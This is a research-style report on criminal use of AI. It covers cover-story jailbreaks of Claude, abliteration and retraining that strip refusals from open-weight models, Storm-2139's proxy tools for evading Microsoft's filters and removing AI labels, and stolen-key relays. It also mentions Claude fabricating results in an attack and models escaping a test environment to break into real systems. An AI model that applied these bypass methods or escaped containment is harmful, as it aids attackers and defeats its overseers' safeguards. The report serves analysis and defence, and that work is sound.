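A long attack depends on many steps going right. If an agent misreads a network or invents a password, the following steps may be useless, and a human has to find the mistake. Claude made such errors even in the Chinese espionage operation, and a weaker model would probably make more. A refusal is often easier to deal with, because the attacker notices it immediately and can rephrase the request or use another model. Skilled attackers can also do the step by hand, but a beginner may have to give up.

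The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and all of them failed. He had already stolen working keys to existing models from several developers, so his persistence suggests he wanted more than a rude or uninhibited model.

Not every skilled attacker needs the best model. APT28's malware, for example, needed a model only to supply commands. Talos also saw someone abandon a model that refused and complete the task with an uncensored one. Demand for frontier models is greatest where the work is long and varied and the attacker cannot write out every step in advance.

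These needs affect what the group buys. Trim needs a jailbreak that works every time a customer starts a scan, so a reliable one is worth money, though he gave away his early methods to build a reputation. Attackers who can use a cover story have little reason to buy a jailbreak, because a cover story is free. The extortionist of 2025 only had to write his once, in a file that Claude Code read in every session.

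Skilled attackers do need many accounts. Agents that work for days use a lot of paid computing, and a developer that notices the attack will close the account. A stolen API key solves both problems for a while and hides the attack among the owner's legitimate traffic. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and his software switched between them automatically. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says forum sellers now offer keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok.

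Monitoring matters more against skilled attackers than against hobbyists because the separate requests in a long attack can look harmless. In the espionage case, monitoring eventually detected the attack after refusals had failed to stop it.

### How common autonomous attacks are

Positive Technologies and ITMO University, whose researchers examined the leaked criminal chatbot, also collected 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks. According to Коммерсантъ, the attackers used AI to gather information, write malicious code, handle stolen data and extort victims. Models acted autonomously or nearly so in only five of the 55 cases (9%).

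Even those five were not all crimes, since they include lawful searches for software flaws and tests in which agents escaped an isolated environment and broke into real systems. Talos describes one such test, disclosed by OpenAI and Hugging Face. During an authorised evaluation with deliberately relaxed safeguards, OpenAI's models escaped their environment, found real weaknesses and compromised working systems. The incident is strong evidence of what models can do, but no criminal directed them and no jailbreak was needed.

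The share of real attacks that are autonomous could be lower or higher than 9%. Companies and journalists are more likely to document unusual attacks, which would make autonomous cases overrepresented. But a criminal whose agents work well may never be caught, and victims often can't tell whether a person or a program carried out the attack. The 55 cases are most useful for correcting the impression, easily gained from a few famous reports, that AI now conducts most attacks by itself.

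### Why developers and forum researchers disagree

Anthropic writes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but the Cambridge researchers found that AI had changed little for most forum members and that beginners got almost nothing out of it. The two were looking at different groups of people. The forum archive covers people who ask for advice, show off and sell things in public. Anthropic sees everyone who uses its models, including spies who would never discuss their work on a forum. But it reports only on the attackers it catches, and it can't follow an attacker who moves to another company's model.

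The cases were also chosen differently. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases for its September report and that they are not typical. Hughes and colleagues wanted to know what was normal. A few very successful attackers would stand out in Anthropic's report but could be missing from a random sample of forum threads.

Anthropic's broader data looks more like the activity on the forums. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the account holders (560) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, as the Chinese spies did. Most people were preparing for an attack, and the data doesn't show how many carried one out. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample is not random.

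Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this increase. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed, so an account can score highly without a known victim. The increase is a good reason for Anthropic to pay attention, but it doesn't mean that successful attacks rose by the same proportion.

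Neither side measures uplift directly. Anthropic defines it as the additional harm that AI makes possible, and judges it by an attack's speed, scale and depth. Measuring it would require knowing what the same people could have done without AI. The claim by Anthropic's investigators that such campaigns once required many skilled people is therefore an informed judgement, though it is hard to believe that one activist could have attacked 42 organisations and built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records in a few months without AI.

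The claim also combines two ideas, that an attacker may need fewer colleagues and that an attacker may need less skill. The cases are good evidence for the first, but the second is less certain because ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, the Russian spies were professionals, and at least one of the Chinese students was qualified enough to interview for a hacking job. It is difficult to tell how much of the activist's apparent skill was his own. Kashif's report of an amateur who broke into 14 companies with AI agents is a better example of a novice gaining new abilities.

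Guru and colleagues have some evidence that skill matters less than it used to. Users' technical sophistication was only weakly related to the rest of their risk scores (a correlation of 0.28). Talos, however, concludes from its logs that skill largely determines what an attacker can achieve with AI. The bulk mailer, for example, understood email systems but not programming, and his AI-written platform kept failing, often because of the AI's own earlier changes. Both findings could be correct, because a novice can ask Claude for something as alarming as an expert would, and receive a high risk score for it, without being able to make the result work.

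All of these sources have some interest in what they report. A report about catching spies makes Anthropic look vigilant and advertises how capable Claude is. In the espionage report, Anthropic argues that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence, which is a reason to buy it. But the company had to admit that attackers had fooled its model, and it volunteered that Claude had fabricated results. Cato and Cisco sell protection against the attacks they describe. The Cambridge researchers have no product to sell, though a study that contradicts the hype also attracts attention.

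Developers' reports are better than forum studies for showing that a kind of attack is possible and how it works. One well-documented case is enough to prove that an AI agent can do most of the work in a break-in. Forum studies are better for showing whether such methods have become common, but a change that began among people who work in private would be slow to appear in them. Trim is interesting partly because he was visible on a forum while doing the kind of work that developers usually find in their own records.

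Investigations of break-ins could help settle the question, because they start with victims instead of people who talk about AI or use a particular model. *Positive Technologies расследовала кибератаку с участием ИИ-агентов* (Ilyukhin, 2026) reports one such investigation at a Russian company. The attackers reached more than ten computers and took data from critical systems in about three hours. The head of the response department at Positive Technologies said AI agents had "presumably" carried out the whole attack, and that it was the first successful one of this kind his team had investigated. That was in November 2026, a year after Anthropic described the Chinese espionage campaign.

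## Open-weight models modified to stop refusing

Trim told his readers to turn to an uncensored model only if Claude refused them, but many other people start with one. Thousands of uncensored models are free to download from Hugging Face, which also hosts training data. Some people want the models for hacking, but the specific use their makers advertise most often is erotic role-play.

### How people remove refusals

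A model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same parameters as everything else it has learned, so someone who downloads the model can train it further to stop refusing.

One way to stop a model refusing is to retrain it on conversations in which the assistant never declines or moralises. The data doesn't have to contain anything harmful, because seeing many questions answered directly makes the model less likely to refuse. Other people retrain on harmful material, such as racist text or sexual role-play, which also teaches the model to write in that style. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 161 datasets without refusals and 398 with harmful content. Uncensored models had written at least 11 of the harmful datasets.

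*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model by retraining it for less than $200, using 2024 technology.

A newer method, "abliteration", comes from research into how refusal works and needs no retraining. Models represent text internally as long lists of numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared these numbers for harmful and harmless requests. In each of 13 open models, they found one consistent difference, called a direction, that controlled whether the model refused. The models answered most of the harmful requests when the researchers suppressed this direction. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too, and one declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

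Abliteration used to require an expert. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published in May 2026, software now does it automatically, sometimes within minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's refusals on safety grounds differ internally from its refusals of tasks it can't do. Abliteration can also change behaviour unrelated to refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave two models and their abliterated versions a decision task that the originals never refused in 10,800 attempts, so any difference had to be a side effect. One abliterated model became less confident in its decisions and the other more confident.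 An agent built on an abliterated model may therefore make different decisions from one built on the original, even on harmless tasks.

Young (2026) compared older and newer models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* and found that refusals were not uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones.

### Why developers cannot reverse the change

ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can fix a jailbreak for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and existing copies keep working even without an internet connection.

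Deleting an uncensored model from one website doesn't remove copies hosted elsewhere. Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting sites for the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face and found 3,826 of them, or a third.

Developers therefore have to act before release. NPR mentions early research in which leaving material about biological weapons out of the training data made harmful answers less common. This has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because removing the refusals doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Omitting such material is less useful against hacking, because models need much of the same knowledge to write and repair ordinary software.

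### Counting uncensored models

Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 language models from Hugging Face, with data up to July 2025. Testing them all would have taken too long, so they mapped how the models were related. Developers often state which earlier model they started from and which data they used. A model is probably uncensored if the earlier model was uncensored or if its training data had no refusals. The researchers labelled 2,436 models from their descriptions, half of them uncensored, and trained software to infer the rest from these relationships. It classed 11,598 models as uncensored.

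That is 68% of the collection, but the researchers had mostly searched for words such as "uncensored" and "lewd", so the percentage can't be applied to Hugging Face as a whole. The site already hosted about 700,000 language models in mid-2024. About three-quarters of the 11,598 are compressed copies that let a model run on a smaller computer. Without them, the total is just under 3,000.

To check the results, the researchers put 55 harmful requests to 84 of the models classed as uncensored and 22 classed as censored. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests on average, and the censored ones 23%. Lin and colleagues concluded that all 84 were uncensored, although they still refused almost a third of the requests. The uncensored models answered 89% of the requests about malware but only 40% of those for adult content, which is surprising given how many people make such models for erotica.

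The researchers also compared modified models with the ones their makers had started from. Each row of the table covers only 12 modified models.

| How people made the model | Harmful requests the starting models answered | Harmful requests the new models answered |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 21% | 78% |
| Abliteration | 13% | 68% |
| Merging several models | 62% | 66% |
| Compression | 72% | 68% |

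Retraining and abliteration removed most of the refusals. Merging combines the parameters of several models. People who merged or compressed these models usually started with at least one that was already uncensored.

### What the download figures include

Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one without proper content filters and ethical safeguards, a definition that includes unmodified models. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general base model from the French company Mistral AI. A base model has been through only the first stage of training and has not learned to refuse. Developers build many kinds of products on such models and may add their own safeguards.

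The list has 25 models with more than a million downloads each. The ten most popular account for nearly half of all the downloads, and none of the ten has "uncensored" in its name. They include two of Mistral's ordinary chat models and a 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, which is less than 2% the size of Mistral-7B and too small to be much help to a criminal. They also include GPT-J 6B, the model behind WormGPT, so criminals do use base models. But GPT-J's 5.9 million downloads are very weak evidence of how many of its users were criminals.

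Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Sokhansanj points out that someone who runs a model on a newly rented computer has to download it again, and the website counts each download.

Sokhansanj's own study gives a better idea of the demand for models that people have deliberately modified. In September 2025 he searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak" and found 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files). Together they had 43 million recorded downloads, only slightly more than the 38 million of a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Lin and colleagues' average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 180 million, and much of the gap probably comes from base models. Sokhansanj also searched for "roleplay", which would inflate his total by bringing in models for ordinary games, but the total also leaves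 out downloads for about a tenth of the repositories, which had no figures.

The 20 most popular accounts had 86% of the downloads, and one that seems to belong to a single person had more than a fifth. Most of the suppliers appear to be individuals or small teams. The most common model size was about eight billion parameters, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. This size helps explain why forum members complain that offline models are much worse than mainstream ones.

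Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, chosen to cover the main model families, favouring large and recent ones. He gave 50 unsafe requests to these and to five unmodified models. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified models with 19.2%. The earlier preprint of his paper, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, reported 74.1% and 18.8%. The later figures are more reliable because the preprint used a different AI model to grade the answers, and its grades agreed less often with Sokhansanj's own judgement.

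Partial answers counted as compliance, which is a low standard. Some requests covered subjects that only some governments restrict, such as material that breaks China's rules on social stability, and the unmodified models often answered those. For requests such as designing a phishing scam, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75% after modification.

Model size made no clear difference to how often a model complied. A 14-billion-parameter model ranked sixth of the 20, ahead of several much larger ones. A small model's compliance is less alarming than it may sound, because the model can still have much less knowledge than a larger one that complies equally often.

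### What people use them for

Makers of uncensored models often list what the models are good for. Lin and colleagues searched these descriptions and found 5,056 models for uncensored content in general, the largest group, along with 3,446 for erotic role-play, 2,369 for sexual stories and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Some models were in more than one group. The figures are some evidence of demand because they reflect what makers expect people to want, but they don't show what users do after downloading a model.

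The researchers also found 52 web applications built on the models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual stories. Two of the seven directories they searched list only sexual chatbots, which probably inflates the share of role-play services. Most of the 52 also let customers choose ordinary models with safeguards.

The researchers found another 229 applications on GitHub. Most were harmless tools such as document readers and voice assistants. Of the 14 they classed as malicious, 11 were for role-play, three were for stories and none were for hacking. One of them, HitlerGPT, imitates Hitler and answered 94% of a set of racist prompts.

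Underground forums yielded much less. Only 32 of 16,106 listings on three forums, including Hack Forums, concerned uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced members explained how to build a free alternative to products such as WormGPT. The small number fits the Cambridge researchers' finding that criminal chatbots attract little practical discussion. The explanations also suggest that these chatbots are hard to sell because a buyer with some technical skill can get the same kind of model for free.

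Lin and colleagues count erotic role-play and sexual stories as "cybercriminal activities", along with hacking and writing malware. That label is too broad, since adults in many countries may legally write sexual fiction, with or without AI. But the researchers had serious reason for concern, because 29 of the 37 role-play services had characters that customers could use to act out the sexual abuse of children. Eleven of the services hid sexual characters until the user turned on a switch, which makes these characters harder for automatic checks to detect.

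Muah.AI, one of the role-play services, had more than 14,000 active users, according to its Discord server, and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month for membership. It ran on two versions of Dolphin, a family of uncensored models that anyone can download for free, and renamed them "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". Lin and colleagues think it did this to hide the models' origin. More expensive memberships added stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and voice calls with the characters.

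Reporters covering a hack of Muah.AI found prompts describing child sexual abuse in the stolen data. The company prohibits child characters and began removing them, but some users evaded the ban by creating an adult character who pretended to be a child. A model that refused such requests might have stopped some of these conversations. Without refusals, the company had to rely on rules about what users uploaded, which covered the character's description more than the chat itself.

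The number of paying customers is uncertain. The researchers found 183 Discord accounts whose owners said they had bought a membership since September 2023. If all of them had paid the lowest price at the same time, revenue would have been about $3,700 a month. The true figure may be much higher, since few people say publicly that they pay for an erotic chatbot.

### The argument over uncensored models

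Eric Hartford, a programmer who released some of the early uncensored models, defended them in a well-known 2023 essay, *Uncensored Models*. He argued that no single culture's values should govern every model, that novelists need characters who do evil things, and that a computer should do what its owner wants.

Refusals get in the way of writing fiction, as a writer in Grosse and Ebert's survey found, and of legitimate security testing. Even people who worry about uncensored models accept some uses. Schwartz told NPR that these models help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a counterterrorism research group that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, said the police might use an uncensored model to simulate a terrorist attack.

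Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular abliteration tool, makes a more political case. He objects that a few companies decide what is acceptable, which he says creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that only powerful people will have unrestricted models, and that this will make their power permanent. This is a reasonable worry, but uncensored models only partly address it. Much of a large company's advantage comes from stronger models and far more computing power, and removing the refusals from a small model gives its user neither.

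Opponents worry about users whom nobody can monitor. NPR reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing, and that someone on a cybercrime forum recommended Weidmann's tool to a person planning scam calls. These are anecdotes, and the first may be a boast. There is no central record of how people use open-weight models, so better evidence of harm is hard to get and supporters can't show that most use is harmless.

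Hunter is more worried about encouragement than about information. Some abliterated models keep a chatbot's cheerful manner and congratulate the user on a plan to build a bomb. An isolated person might take the praise seriously. A refusal at least interrupts the conversation, even if the person could find the same facts in a library.

Weidmann compares AI to a search engine and says that criminals use it because it is a tool. The comparison works fairly well for a model that repeats published information, but less well for an agent that can break into a network, because the agent does some of the criminal's work. A small model that writes erotica on a home computer probably adds very little to anyone's ability to commit a serious crime, so the case for leaving it alone is strong. The case for testing models that can do dangerous work before they are released is just as strong, because the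 developer can't recall them afterward. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, recommends that developers run such tests.

Mainstream companies could also reduce the demand by letting adults turn on explicit fiction in ordinary chatbots. Fewer adults would then have a reason to download a model that will also help with fraud. Sokhansanj similarly suggests in a preprint that developers should let people adapt a model to their own values so that they don't feel compelled to use a fully uncensored one.

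### What hosting companies allow

According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face reviewed models in 2025 only after users reported them. They say that uploading an uncensored model breaks the website's content policy, and that only 1,916 of the 11,598 models carried the label "Not-For-All-Audiences", which warns visitors but doesn't stop them from downloading the model. Their reading of the policy seems too strict, since it would mean that Mistral AI broke the policy by publishing its own base model.

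The researchers reported their findings to Hugging Face and the five other hosting sites. OpenCSG and WiseModel thanked them and promised improvements. OpenCSG had copies of 2,473 of the models, and WiseModel had one.

Hugging Face had not banned such models by the end of May 2026. NPR found more than 6,000 abliterated models there, compared with about 600 in 2024, though the count may include compressed copies. GitHub still offered the tools for making them, although it had been removing collections of jailbreaks. In late April, NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. NPR points out that anyone can download such software from two well-known public websites, but one of the members, Andy Ogles, said after the demonstration that it was available on "kind of the black market".

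Companies that run models for their customers have been more selective. OpenRouter gives software developers access to many companies' models through one service. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found that only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter was uncensored. A company that runs a model has to process every forbidden request itself, which probably makes it more cautious than a website that only stores the files.

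National rules may not have much effect either. Sokhansanj writes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site, but Lin and colleagues found that the site hosted 1,670 of the models they counted as uncensored. Some of these may be ordinary base models that the authorities don't object to.

Licences are another possible restriction. Google's terms for its Gemma models forbid users to circumvent the safety filters, and Young withheld his modified versions of Gemma 2 while releasing most of the others from his study. But this depended on his willingness to follow the terms. Of the 52 web applications that Lin and colleagues found, 25 made money from models whose licences prohibit commercial use.

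A host that wanted to reduce the supply could start with the 20 accounts that get most of the downloads. This would inconvenience casual users, who would have to look for a less familiar website. Determined users already have copies, and Weidmann told NPR that he is preparing to keep his tool available if the large platforms remove abliterated models. The International AI Safety Report suggests a narrower measure, limiting access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. This would leave most fiction and research unaffected, although a host would often have to guess a model's purpose from its maker's description.

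### How far open models trail closed ones

The risk from uncensored models depends heavily on how good the underlying open-weight models are. The International AI Safety Report puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed models. Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimate a similar lag of 5 to 13 months on cybersecurity tasks. According to Коммерсантъ, the researchers think this short lag makes it noticeably easier to become an attacker.

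If the estimates are right, an ability that only closed models have today will usually be available in a downloadable model within about a year. An uncensored version is likely to follow soon after. Sokhansanj found that the number of modified models jumped after major open-weight releases, and he infers that some people have routines for modifying each new model.

Most people will wait longer than that to run a comparable model at home. The strongest open-weight models need far more computing power than a gaming computer has, and the versions that do fit are smaller or heavily compressed. A criminal group can rent the hardware, as Trim advised his readers to do, but it depends on a hosting company that could notice the activity and close its account. An open-weight model that matches a closed one on separate tasks may not match it in a long attack, and Trim still gave the hardest work to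 Claude.

The delay gives defenders some time. Security researchers told NPR that companies can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers find them with open-weight models. But organisations that are slow to install the fixes may still be vulnerable when an uncensored model can find the same flaws.

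## Storm-2139 and the trade in stolen AI access

People who want to use a closed model without paying, or without using their own name, need somebody else's account. The best-documented group accused of selling such access is one Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Almost everything public about the group comes from Microsoft's lawsuit against its alleged members, and consists of allegations rather than court findings.

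### Microsoft's allegations

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that people were using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. The customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, paid for the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the intruders used a program that let users describe a picture in a simple form, without writing any code. A second piece of software, a server called a reverse proxy, passed each request to Microsoft and sent the finished picture back. Because the requests carried a stolen key, Microsoft's computers treated them as coming from the paying customer.

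Microsoft also alleges that the software helped users get past the company's filters. It tried to stop the service from rewriting prompts that contained suspicious words, and it told users when a filter had rejected a prompt, so they could learn what the filters let through. It could also remove the hidden label that marks a picture as made by AI.

It is less clear how the group got the keys. In a blog post, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, Microsoft wrote that members had collected exposed credentials from public sources. Keys are commonly exposed when programmers leave them in code that anyone can read online, where other people's software finds them. But in the complaint, filed the same day, Microsoft said that it did not know exactly how the defendants had obtained all the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in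 stolen data.

Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price; and users, who made the images. In a February 2025 blog post, it named four people who went by Fiz, Drago, cg-dot and Asakuri, and placed them in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls all four "primary developers" of the tools, but a diagram in the same post lists only cg-dot as a creator and the other three as providers.

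The users allegedly made thousands of harmful images, including sexual ones of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft has withheld the images, prompts and celebrities' names to avoid spreading the material, which protects the victims but prevents outsiders from checking the description. The complaint covers seven users and accuses four of making such images. The other three, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, got into the service but do not seem to have made anything that broke its rules. They may only have wanted a free image generator.

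### The lawsuit and the reaction to it

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. The judge allowed the company to seize a website that Microsoft considered instrumental to the scheme, and the papers became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's case-tracking page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

The amended complaint makes seven claims, including computer fraud, racketeering and interference with Microsoft's contracts. In one, Microsoft argues that its API key system is a lock on its copyrighted software. It asks for $200 to $2,500 for each time a defendant got around the lock and alleges at least 2,500 instances, so this claim could be worth $500,000 to $6.25 million. In another, Microsoft objects that the hidden label on the images names it as their source. The celebrities are not parties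 to the case.

Once the papers were public, people on the group's channels speculated about who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, while others emailed the lawyers to accuse each other. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quotes one who wrote that "the old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything". The writer pointed instead to a Discord server that offered Azure access for over $100, and claimed that its proxy had more than 3,500 users, while another emailer told the lawyers to look for Drago.

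These anonymous accusations come from people with a reason to shift the blame. They do suggest that some members saw a difference between sharing access and selling it, although the owner of a stolen key would get the same bill either way.

In February 2025, Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad. To avoid complicating any criminal case, it had dropped its claims against a person in Illinois but kept the right to refile them. It also withheld the name of a person in Florida. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* describes the criminal investigations as pending, but Microsoft called them potential.

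Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations up to June 2026, mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from other cases. Its entry for Storm-2139 mentions a court order to seize domains, but no arrest, judgment or damages. The allegations therefore still appear to be unproven.

### Who pays for the computing

Charges on a stolen key keep growing until the owner notices or the account reaches a spending limit. The reseller pays almost nothing, because the proxy software is free and the victim is billed for the computing. His main work is finding new keys as owners cancel the old ones.

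The AI company sees only the victim's account, so its monitoring flags the victim rather than the person using the stolen key. When Microsoft confirms repeated abuse on Azure, for example, it emails the customer and may eventually suspend the account. A customer whose key was stolen at least learns from the email that something is wrong.

Reliable figures for losses are scarce. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft says its investigation cost well over $5,000, the threshold for a claim under the computer fraud law, but gives no total. Sysdig, a cloud security vendor, published a more detailed estimate for a single proxy that used stolen keys from several providers. Information Security Buzz reports that the proxy's customers used over two billion tokens, worth nearly $50,000, in four and a half days. Of this, $38,951.55 was for Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most expensive model.

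Another proxy sold access for $30 a month. If Sysdig's estimate is right, a seller who paid full price for that much use would need about 11,000 subscribers to break even. A seller with stolen keys can profit from a few dozen.

Thieves have also begun to look for access more systematically. Between December 2025 and January 2026, decoy servers run by the security company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day, according to Techzine. Three connected groups found AI servers left open to the internet, checked that the servers worked and sold access to them. The figures count attempts on decoys, so they don't show how many real servers the attackers took over.

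Companies that use several AI models often send all their requests through one gateway, which stores the keys. One break-in can therefore give a thief keys for several providers. Microsoft (2026) described break-ins at such gateways in August.

Some thieves use the access themselves. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs, which also runs decoys, caught three operators using its servers to power hacking tools. One had given an AI agent a persona designed to suppress refusals.

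### Demand from role-players

Microsoft's case is about images, but people who want sexual role-play in text also create demand for stolen access. In October 2024, Krebs on Security reported that criminals were using stolen cloud credentials to run sexual chat services. The security company Permiso had left a key exposed as bait, and somebody used it to make tens of thousands of requests in two days, almost all of them for sexual role-play.

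Running an uncensored model at home would keep such chats private, but role-players seem to want stronger models. Muah.AI, the service that Lin and colleagues studied, could charge extra for them. Someone who jailbreaks a mainstream model for role-play may lose the account, which matters less if the account belongs to someone else.

Long stories are also expensive. The model does not retain earlier messages, so the software has to send the whole story again with each new one. If a chat has 100 exchanges and every message is 200 tokens long, the finished story is only 40,000 tokens, but the software sends about two million in total. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for text sent to Claude 3 Opus, so sending them would cost $30, as much as a month's subscription to the proxy mentioned above.

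This is also a reason to think Sysdig's estimate is too high. Its figure for Claude 3 Opus works out at exactly $45 per million tokens, the midpoint between the $15 price for text sent to the model and the $75 price for text it wrote. In a long chat, nearly all the tokens are sent to the model. If the proxy's customers were mostly role-players, the Claude bill would have been closer to $14,000 than to $39,000, which is still a serious loss for a small business in less than five days.

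Role-players are good customers for a reseller because they want to talk to a favourite character every day, while a hacker may need a model for only one job. They also need a new key whenever the old one stops working. Many role-players would never break into an account, but their regular payments give thieves a reason to keep looking for keys. People with worse aims can also use a proxy built for stories.

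Proxy operators work hard to keep up with new models. Sysdig found one who added DeepSeek's R1 to a proxy the day after the model's release on 20 January 2025. Another proxy already held 55 DeepSeek keys.

### Relay servers and regional bans

In September 2026, Team Cymru, a company that sells information about online threats, reported finding 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning. The count later passed 80,000, according to Markovic's September 2026 article for Help Net Security. A relay pools many AI accounts and gives each customer a separate key, so the AI company sees only the relay. Storm-2139's proxy worked much the same way. Ordinary companies also use relays to reduce their costs, so a relay is not evidence of a crime.

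Resellers obtain much of the access sold through relays without stolen keys, using methods that harm different victims. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, reports that they abuse free trials and unprotected customer-support chatbots, and sometimes pay with stolen cards or reverse their payments afterwards.

| Source of the access | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|
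| Stolen API key | The key's owner |
| Private AI server left open to the internet | The server's owner |
| Free trial or promotional credit | The company that offers it |
| Customer-support chatbot | The business that runs it |
| Stolen card or reversed payment | The cardholder, bank or AI company |
| Subscription shared among many customers | The reseller, and the AI company if use is heavy |

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into a service other programs can use. Most of them (93%) date from 2026. One project turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's support chatbot into a coding assistant. Of the 62 AI services whose terms were available, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. These projects break contracts and use computing that companies meant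 for others, but most of their users probably want a cheaper model rather than one with fewer safeguards.

Relays also help people in China, where American AI companies do not allow the use of their models. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) attributes the ban to the US government, but Dagher, Xiao and Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes it to the companies. The latter also describes about six resellers working in one Beijing office building. Such resellers advertise openly on the shopping site Taobao and take payment through WeChat or Alipay. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 such services and found that 40 also accepted cryptocurrency.

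Some of this demand is academic. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) notes that major AI conferences accept many papers from regions where researchers cannot officially buy access to the leading models. Resellers offer these researchers the models at a discount.

Customers take some risk, because a relay can record everything that passes through it. China's Ministry of State Security warned developers in June about leaks and illicit data trading (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

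Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, reports that people use other relays to disguise activity from hacked accounts and to power nudify services. Team Cymru's evidence is mostly about where connections came from, and it doesn't establish that the whole network is malicious, as the title implies. In one group of 304 relays, the researchers saw connections from more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong. They could not read the prompts or the answers, so they could not tell whether someone was writing code or committing fraud.

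American officials are most worried about distillation, in which a company collects a strong model's answers and uses them to train its own. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese developers of doing this, partly through relays.

Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent Anthropic about 81 gigabytes of data in eight days and received 1.4 gigabytes back. Team Cymru thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but could not confirm distillation. Coding agents produce a similar imbalance because, like role-play software, they keep resending earlier text. Distillation also depends on collecting answers, and these relays received comparatively little data.

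People can use the same relay to get around a regional ban or to hide abuse. If thousands of programmers share a relay with one person who makes sexual images of strangers, the AI company sees a busy account with a small share of abusive requests. Banning the account stops that person only until the relay switches to another account.

### What the countermeasures achieved

Cancelling the stolen keys had the clearest effect on Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges that the defendants used the keys from at least July to September 2024, and would have continued if it had not invalidated and replaced them. It did so about three months before the lawsuit. But cancelling stolen keys does not prevent the theft of others, and Microsoft told the court that the defendants would probably resume once they had more.

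Better protection of API keys would also have helped. Microsoft advises customers to use logins tied to a person's identity and permissions for important work, but most Azure services accept API keys by default, even though keys are easier to steal.

Unlike cancelling keys, the lawsuit enabled Microsoft to seize the website, helped it identify several defendants, and set members against each other. Microsoft claims that its action cut off the group's revenue but offers no figures. Collecting damages from people in Iran or Vietnam would be difficult. Exposure may have frightened some members into stopping, but the quarrels alone don't prove it.

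The wider trade continued after the seizure. Weeks later, in late January 2025, the proxies that Sysdig found with DeepSeek keys were running software with the same name as the proxy in Microsoft's complaint. Anyone could copy the code, so taking down one website did not remove the tool. In 2026, some of the attackers Anthropic caught still relied on stolen keys.

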